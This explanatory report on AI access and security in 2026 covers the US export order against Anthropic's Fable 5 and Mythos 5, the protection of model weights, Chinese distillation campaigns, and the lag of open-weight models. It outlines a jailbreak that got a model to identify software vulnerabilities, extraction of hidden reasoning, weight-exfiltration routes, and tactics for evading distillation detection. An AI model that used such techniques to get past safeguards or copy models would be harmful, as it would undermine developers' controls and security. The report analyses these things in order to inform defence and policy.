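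### When a shortage of chips limits access

A shortage of chips can also keep people from using a model that is open to anyone. The weights take up the same amount of memory whether one person is using the model or thousands are, and each conversation needs some memory of its own. Take Kimi K3, whose file is 1,560 gigabytes, and suppose that each conversation needs one more gigabyte. H100s have 80 gigabytes each, so:

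20 H100s: 1,600 − 1,560 = room for 40 conversations

64 H100s: 5,120 − 1,560 = room for 3,560 conversations

With about three times as many chips, the operator can serve 89 times as many people at once. This is probably one reason Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, although the model fits on twenty H100s. The same arithmetic applies to large closed models, so a developer that is short of chips may have to limit its best model to some customers or to some hours of use.

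When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, most subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it. After a week they had to pay for it separately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company did not explain the limit. A chip shortage is a likely cause, since Anthropic's share prospectus describes more demand than it could serve, but the company may also have wanted to charge more for its best model. New data centres would help only to the extent that a chip shortage caused the limit.

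### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved the release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, by phrasing requests so that it would identify software vulnerabilities.

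Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. In the letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), he told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

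Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence, his legal authority and his criteria for restoring access.

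Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed organisations listed in an annex to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the approved users as a set of US organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the order. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

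On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

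### Security risk, overreaction or politics?

According to Reuters, which saw the first letter, Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that he had given no details. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account in public. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the result was to make a cyber weapon operable.

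Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same tasks, and less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write that code too, including the small Haiku 4.5.

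Anthropic stood to benefit from these results. But the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that a security researcher who had reviewed the findings also thought Amazon's staff had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's technical staff had a higher opinion of Fable 5's safeguards than Lutnick's order implied.

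Even so, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says it will keep refining the filter to reduce these false alarms.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that the government was targeting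 Anthropic and points out that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing its reasons.

The best evidence on this question is how the government treated other developers, and it is mixed. OpenAI also had to hold back its new model that month, which suggests a general worry about cyber abilities. But the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch, while it gave Anthropic an order three days after Anthropic's launch. Officials may have been sincerely worried about Fable 5 and also less patient with a company they disliked.

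Some members of the European Parliament called the order proof of an American "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The facts support him, since Lutnick made no distinction between allies and rivals, and Americans lost the models too. But a European hospital that relies on the models loses the service even if nobody intended that.

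### Is using a model from abroad an export?

American export law lets the government control "technology", which it defines as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the same instrument that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025. Such a letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

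Of the three things Rozenshtein says such an order could control, the weights fit the law best, because they are the actual technology. But a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the weights, so controlling them would mainly have stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from working on the model. Some of those employees might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

The government could also try to control what the model writes. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology if somebody needed them to use hacking tools that are already controlled. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

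The order went further and treated access itself as an export, although BIS had said for years that it was not. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which using software in the cloud is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January, also implies that BIS needs a new law to control remote use.

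Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. BIS's regulations also allow it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk. But Lutnick applied the regulation to every foreign person, whatever their country. He also did not identify the controlled item for which the models were supposedly necessary.

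Supporters of the order can argue from its purpose that if a model helps someone in Moscow break into a power company, it makes little difference that the weights stayed in Virginia. That is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but a weaker argument that existing law already covers such use, because the same reasoning would treat a great deal of ordinary online software as an export.

A court may not decide the question soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days, which may leave the judge with nothing to rule on. The four members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had skipped the public notice and interagency consultation that the 2018 law requires (Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)). BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips does not settle the question either. It depends mainly on control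 over the chips, which cross borders, while a model can be sold through a paid interface without crossing one.

### The earlier control on weights

The government had already tried a public rule for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its country tiers for chips, also created ECCN 4E091, a category covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

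An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Developers typically get less than half of that in practice, so suppose they get 40 per cent:

10²⁶ ÷ (990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 253 billion seconds, or about 8,000 years on one chip

A developer would therefore need about 32,000 H100s for three months to reach the threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 per cent as much chip time, so the rule would not have covered V3 even if DeepSeek had been an American company and had kept the weights secret.

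The rule exempted all open weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even above the threshold, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Licensing the export of a model makes little sense when anyone can download a better one. The control would also shrink each time a developer published a stronger open-weight model, without BIS doing anything. Companies headquartered in the United States and some allied countries could move their own weights abroad without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

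BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered cloud companies, which were to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted to rent computing power to train a model above the threshold. Otherwise, such a customer could have created the weights on American machines and taken them to its own country.

BIS never enforced the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Until then, the law firm Pillsbury notes, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring it. 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but Lutnick did not rely on it. It would have been little use to him, because it controlled the movement of weights and Anthropic was not moving any.

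With 4E091 gone, no published rule sets the point at which a model needs a licence. The government can still send letters under the 2018 law, as it did in June, but developers find this power harder to plan for because they learn about the limit only when the letter arrives. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical criteria, using a temporary category for newly controlled items.

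An executive order of 2 June 2026 also lets developers voluntarily show the government a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, describes the combination of voluntary reviews and export letters as a de facto licensing regime. OpenAI's experience supports this description. It limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not ideal. Companies have a strong reason to agree to such requests when they have just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

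Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process with clear and fair standards. In another Lawfare article, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the government should regulate AI at home instead. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of encryption software, which the United States tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. The code spread anyway, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. The comparison works well for published weights but less well for hosted models, because their users have no weights to copy.

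### Which hedges would have worked?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments dependent on foreign models negotiate guarantees, host models locally, keep open-weight models in reserve and share capacity with their neighbours. The June 2026 order is a useful test of this advice because we know what it covered and how long it lasted.

Most customers could have managed with something simpler, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available, but they had to know where they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some business software automatically switches to a supplier's latest model, and that a replacement might need new checks on data handling and quality. A hospital that had already tested a second model could have switched to it that evening. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using at least two suppliers,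 preferably under different governments, because a second American supplier would not help if the US government restricted all American suppliers.

#### Negotiated guarantees

A guarantee of continued access would have to come from the US government. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept the models running, because Anthropic had to obey the order. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, compensation, and exceptions for allies.

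Even if France had obtained a promise that its public services would be exempt, Anthropic could not have kept them connected on 12 June if it did not know which accounts belonged to them, or if the exemption did not cover their Belgian and Moroccan staff. The exemption of 26 June avoided both problems by listing organisations and including their foreign employees. An allied government would need the same kind of list, agreed in advance and already in Anthropic's systems.

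A government would also have to trust the promise. Lutnick kept the power to change his list whenever he liked, and a future commerce secretary could do the same with a list of allies. Governments may also have to make concessions for guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China in return for closer access to American AI. A promise makes a sudden cut-off less likely, but a government that relies on it alone has no fallback if US policy changes.

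#### Local hosting

A data centre protects its owner from losing access to a model only if it holds weights that the owner can run without the developer. For most governments, that means an open-weight model or a licensed copy of a closed one. Owning a data centre, or choosing a cloud region in Frankfurt or London, would not have helped anyone whose applications called Fable 5 over the internet.

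The Sovereign AI Index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite found foreign partners in about 70 per cent of national AI projects, and four-fifths of those partners were American. These projects replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. That can still be an improvement in an emergency, because an order blocking new deliveries would not stop chips that are already installed. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the cost of competing at the frontier.

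#### Open-weight reserves

A stored copy of an open-weight model would have worked on 12 June, if the owner also had chips to run it. It would have been an older model than Kimi K3, which came out in July. How well such a model replaces a closed one depends on the task. Anthropic's tests show that Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but those were easy to find, so this does not mean K2.7 could match Fable 5 in general.

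The chips are the expensive part. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, renting 64 H100s to run K3 would cost about $1.3 million a year:

64 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.35 ≈ $1.3 million

That is a lot for one health authority to spend on machines it hopes never to need. It could save most of the money by storing the weights and renting chips after a cut-off, but in a shortage it might find none, especially if thousands of other customers were trying to rent them at the same time.

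Governments could also interfere with open-weight models. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping the weights on local disks, because a website that distributes or hosts a model can close as suddenly as a paid interface. They also report that analysts think Beijing might stop its companies from publishing their best models, for instance after someone used one against Chinese interests. A copy already on disk would keep working but slowly fall behind newer models.

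#### Pooled capacity

Ten health authorities could share a rented group of 64 chips for about $130,000 a year each. If one member's local server failed, it could use the shared chips while the others carried on as usual. But if the US government withdrew a model, all ten would lose it within hours and need the chips at the same time, leaving each with guaranteed room for only about 356 conversations.

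It would be better to use large public computers that already have other work. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, enough for 84 groups of 64. If each chip had only as much memory as an H100, together they could hold about 300,000 conversations with K3. Researchers use the machine on normal days and would have to stop during an emergency. Beforehand, the government would need to decide which services came first, load the weights and practise the changeover. Countries without such a machine could buy a share in a neighbour's, if the neighbour would honour the agreement even when its own hospitals were also waiting for access.

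#### How much protection is worth paying for?

An 18-day interruption does not by itself justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars, because most users could switch to another good model. The case for a larger reserve depends on the possibility of a longer or broader order. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the government to use the power again now that it has shown it can. But the United States loses customers when it does so. The think tank CEPA reports that European and Asian buyers began looking for steadier suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese models. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they will press the government not to repeat the episode.

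Companies that used Mythos 5 to search for security holes had the fewest alternatives. No public model could do that work as well, according to Anthropic, and no country outside the United States and China could have trained a substitute. Until the controls ended, only a place on Lutnick's list would have helped them. On 30 June, Anthropic was still asking the government to restore access for its foreign Glasswing partners.

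## How can model weights be stolen or imitated, and what protects them?

Lutnick's order of June 2026 reached every user of Fable 5 because nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners had the weights. It would not have affected a thief with a copy of the weights, or a company that had trained its own model on Fable's answers. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, produces only a partial copy, whereas theft yields the model itself. But distillation requires only an account or someone else's transcripts. Mahmood, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, distinguished distillation from the "perennial" methods of theft and espionage.

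Theft or distillation can undo a control on access all at once. Twenty smuggled H100s add only twenty chips to a country's supply, but a single leaked file of model weights can reach every organisation that has the hardware to run the model. A distilled copy spreads just as widely if its maker publishes the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND graded the protection of weights by the attacker that it should stop. Most later discussions use this scale:

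| Level | Attacker that the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same agencies |

SL4 and SL5 involve the same agencies but differ in how much those agencies are willing to spend on one target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, lists 38 distinct routes to the weights. A developer that closes 37 of them may still be at a low security level if the remaining one is easy to exploit.

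RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set requirements for an SL5 data centre, and it aims to do so without making researchers too much less productive. A later RAND report extends the scale to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, messages and people's heads.

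### What developers promise

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers do not publish the security level they have reached, then offers his own estimate. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put its fictional leading American developer at SL2 in early 2026, which was also a guess.

Anthropic came closest to making a checkable claim in May 2025, when it introduced stronger security alongside its Claude Opus 4 model. It said it had more than 100 controls in place, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The standard was meant to prevent theft by criminal groups and most employees, but not by states that specifically targeted the company or by insiders with special access to the weights. This is roughly equivalent to SL3, but with a weaker commitment on insiders.

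In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains these commitments, and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The new version relies on published goals and risk reports, so outsiders can see the company's goals but have less assurance about what it will do if it misses them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. It describes types of security controls but does not commit the company to a RAND security level.

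### Limiting outgoing data

Weights are much larger than the text a model writes, and a developer can use this against a thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however clever the attack. For a file of 1.4 terabytes, or 11.2 trillion bits, the time depends on the speed of the outgoing connection:

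1 gigabit per second: 11,200 seconds, or about 3 hours

1 megabit per second: 11.2 million seconds, or about 130 days

A three-hour theft can be over before security staff have time to respond to an alarm. A theft that takes 130 days gives them many chances to notice it, and the developer may have released a better model by the time it finishes. But the developer has to allow for compression, which would cut the time for the same model to 81 days at 2.5 bits per weight.

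Customers also need some of the outgoing capacity. A token is about four characters, or 32 bits, so a customer receiving 50 tokens a second uses 1,600 bits per second. One megabit per second is enough for 625 such customers, or for 5,000 if the developer compresses the text to an eighth of its size. But a chatbot serving a million people at once needs 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to carry the weights out in about two hours. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off the customers, but one who used 1 per cent of it could still copy the weights in eight days. A limit on outgoing data therefore works much better for a model with a few hundred approved partners than for a popular one.

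*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise in which the most capable model never writes to customers directly. A weaker model sends it short questions, receives a few bits in reply and writes the full answer. Answers would presumably be somewhat worse on tasks that need the stronger model's wording or detail.

Another defence is to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) assumes that an attacker already controls the server running the model. A separate, trusted machine can then test whether the model would plausibly have written the outgoing text in response to the prompt. This is possible because the server's job is so predictable. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also recommends limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre, so that an intruder cannot quickly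 move the weights to a computer with a faster connection.

None of this stops someone who takes the weights out another way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly excludes developers' laptops and the physical theft of machines. According to the FAR.AI talk, some weights are still on researchers' own hardware, although companies will probably confine them to data centres.

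People with permission to use the weights have caused some of the best-known leaks. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed model that the French developer had provided for early testing. Insiders have also been accused of taking secrets other than weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for allegedly taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Developers have to guard against insiders by giving fewer people access, requiring a second person's approval and keeping records of every copy.

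### Encrypted processing on accelerators

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen hard drive, but an accelerator normally has to decrypt them to do arithmetic on them, which leaves them exposed while in use. Confidential computing, which Nvidia has offered since the H100, reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware. The chip first signs a description of its firmware and settings with a secret key installed at the factory. The developer's server checks the description and, if it is acceptable, releases the key that decrypts the weights. An administrator at the cloud company who copied the files from the disk or intercepted them in transit would get only encrypted data.

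*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* calls such hardware protection promising but notes that many servers lack it. A large model runs on several chips, so the links between them also need protection, which Nvidia added with Blackwell. The chip decrypts the weights for any program it has approved, so the protection fails if an attacker has taken over that program. In October 2025, academic researchers showed in a project called TEE.fail that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the checks these systems rely on, using equipment that cost under $1,000.

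If these weaknesses can be fixed, encrypted processing could give more buyers access to closed models. A developer that wouldn't trust a hospital with a plain copy of the weights might let it run an encrypted copy. The hospital could then keep patient records on its own machines. An order like Lutnick's would still work, because the developer could refuse to release the key the next time the servers restarted.

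### How distillation makes a partial copy

To distil a model, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" and keeps the answers. It then trains a "student" to give a high probability to each token that the teacher wrote:

Loss = −sum of ln(p), where p is the student's probability for each of the teacher's tokens

A token that the student assigned a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 90 per cent adds 0.11. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss.

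Developers routinely distil their own models (teachers) into smaller, cheaper ones (students), and they can see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible token. An outsider usually sees only the token it chose. If the teacher gave "mild" a probability of 60 per cent and "moderate" 40 per cent, one answer shows only one of the two words. Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, give the student much more to learn from. A teacher can also grade the student's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric for use in reinforcement learning.

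A student model trained on transcripts of a teacher model's answers mostly learns what those transcripts cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the transcripts. A small student may also lack the capacity to learn everything the teacher can do, and it picks up the teacher's mistakes.

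Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability in a subject that the training examples cover well. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes training a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them with R1's reasoning. The smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning scored 47. This is close to the best case for a copier, because DeepSeek was copying its own model and had all of its reasoning.

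### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. TechInformed reports that Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

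The numbers grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven laboratories and gives counts for five. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means all three months.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
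| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In June, Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added.

The counts also don't show how much training data each laboratory obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, while keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and these may not appear in any count of fraudulent accounts.

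OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller case that began in the first week of July, an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, with a core group linked to Moonshot. OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded.

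The US government backed the developers. In an April memo, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in an advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the American models each company targeted and explains how the companies disguised their requests.

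China's embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation. Tian Feng, a former research head at SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-owned *Global Times*). Distillation is common, as he says, but that doesn't answer the charge of fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

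### How much ability did the copies gain?

Nobody outside the companies has measured how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the published figures do not show it. CyberScoop reports that the American agencies inferred from the scale of distillation that it was a critical part of China's industrial policy. But a large number of requests shows how much the laboratories wanted the data, and is weaker evidence of what they gained from it.

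Anthropic says its own experiments produced "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It also reports that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. The report gives no scores or details that would let others check these claims, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The DeepSeek experiment at least makes a large gain in reasoning plausible.

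Kratsios was more sceptical, saying in his memo that copiers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models but can sell something similar for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also doubted that the copied abilities would last as developers got better at stopping distillation.

The missing measurement matters for the argument about chip controls. Anthropic says that Chinese models owe much of their progress to distillation, and that their success is therefore poor evidence that the controls have failed. If Anthropic is right, a laboratory that lost access to American models should fall behind. One test would be to compare the laboratories Anthropic has accused with ByteDance, which it has not. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that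 ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress. But ByteDance also has more money than most of its competitors, so the comparison would be hard to interpret.

### Which defences slow distillation?

#### Account checks and rate limits

Banning a fraudulent account does little by itself. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and can demand proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. This makes each new account more expensive, but the identity check also turns away honest users who can't or won't provide a document. A company can still pass the check by hiring people who have valid documents.

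Limits on requests work against some campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million requests a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each. With a cap of 100 a day it would have needed 30,000 accounts. But Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts and ten days:

300,000 ÷ (5,380 × 10) ≈ 5.6 requests per account per day

An ordinary customer makes more requests than that in a morning, so any limit low enough to catch it would also have blocked ordinary customers. Anthropic has also begun to charge for requests it blocks, but this deters someone paying with a stolen card less.

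#### Detecting patterns

Anthropic trains classifiers to recognise distillation by patterns such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from hundreds of accounts, since a single prompt can look harmless. Anthropic says under 0.1 per cent of legitimate use sets off its newest system, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to each request, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

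Detection is hardest when real people write the prompts. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' conversations with American models. Those customers ask the same varied questions as ordinary users, so the developer has to identify the reseller by means other than the prompts.

#### Hiding the reasoning

Developers now show customers a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the full version encrypted, so someone trying to copy the model gets its answers without most of the reasoning behind them. Honest customers also see only the summary, which makes it harder for programmers to find out why a model made a mistake.

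The first versions of these protections had flaws. Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to restate reasoning that was meant to stay hidden, and independent researchers found similar weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No one broke the encryption, and the researchers could not repeat their attacks after the companies responded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company's latest methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent, though this evidence is early and self-reported. The same cut would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 and 15 million, still more than the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measures the amount of reasoning extracted, and not every exchange makes a useful example.

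The defences also push copiers towards other models. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. It was then preparing GLM-5.3, which the US government's testing centre rated the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. In October *The Information* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this report relies on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support it.

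Developers can reduce this displacement by sharing what they learn, as OpenAI did when it passed its findings to an industry group and to the government. Each company also has a reason to be lenient, because distillers pay for access until it catches them. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue. Supplying a model only to selected partners works better. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models and has seen no attempts to distil them, but the restriction also keeps out many honest buyers.

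#### Legal action

Developers' clearest legal claim is for breach of contract, since their terms generally forbid customers to use model outputs to train competing models. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Copyright is unlikely to settle that question, because American law does not protect text without a human author. The use of fraudulent accounts and stolen cards would be easier to prosecute, but the people responsible may be anonymous or in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

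Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that the United States can beat what they call the distillation ecosystem. Sanctions could still hurt a company like Alibaba, which has customers and investors abroad, but a small reseller has much less to lose and can reopen under another name.

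## Are openly released weights an adequate substitute?

An open-weight model is the obvious replacement for a customer who has lost access to a closed one, because nobody can switch off a copy on the customer's own disk. But the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones, the largest need a lot of hardware, and the customer has no sure way to check whether anyone has tampered with the weights.

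### How many months behind?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than it.

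The result depends on what counts as "significantly better". Benchmark scores are noisy, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of them. They treated an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

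Leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking and other cyber tasks in July 2026, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

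Open-weight models appear further behind when developers cannot see the test questions in advance. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models in April, while CAISI (2026), whose tests included some that were not public, put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the team that runs one of them, measured the time on each benchmark between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, probably because developers train their models on tasks that resemble the public tests.

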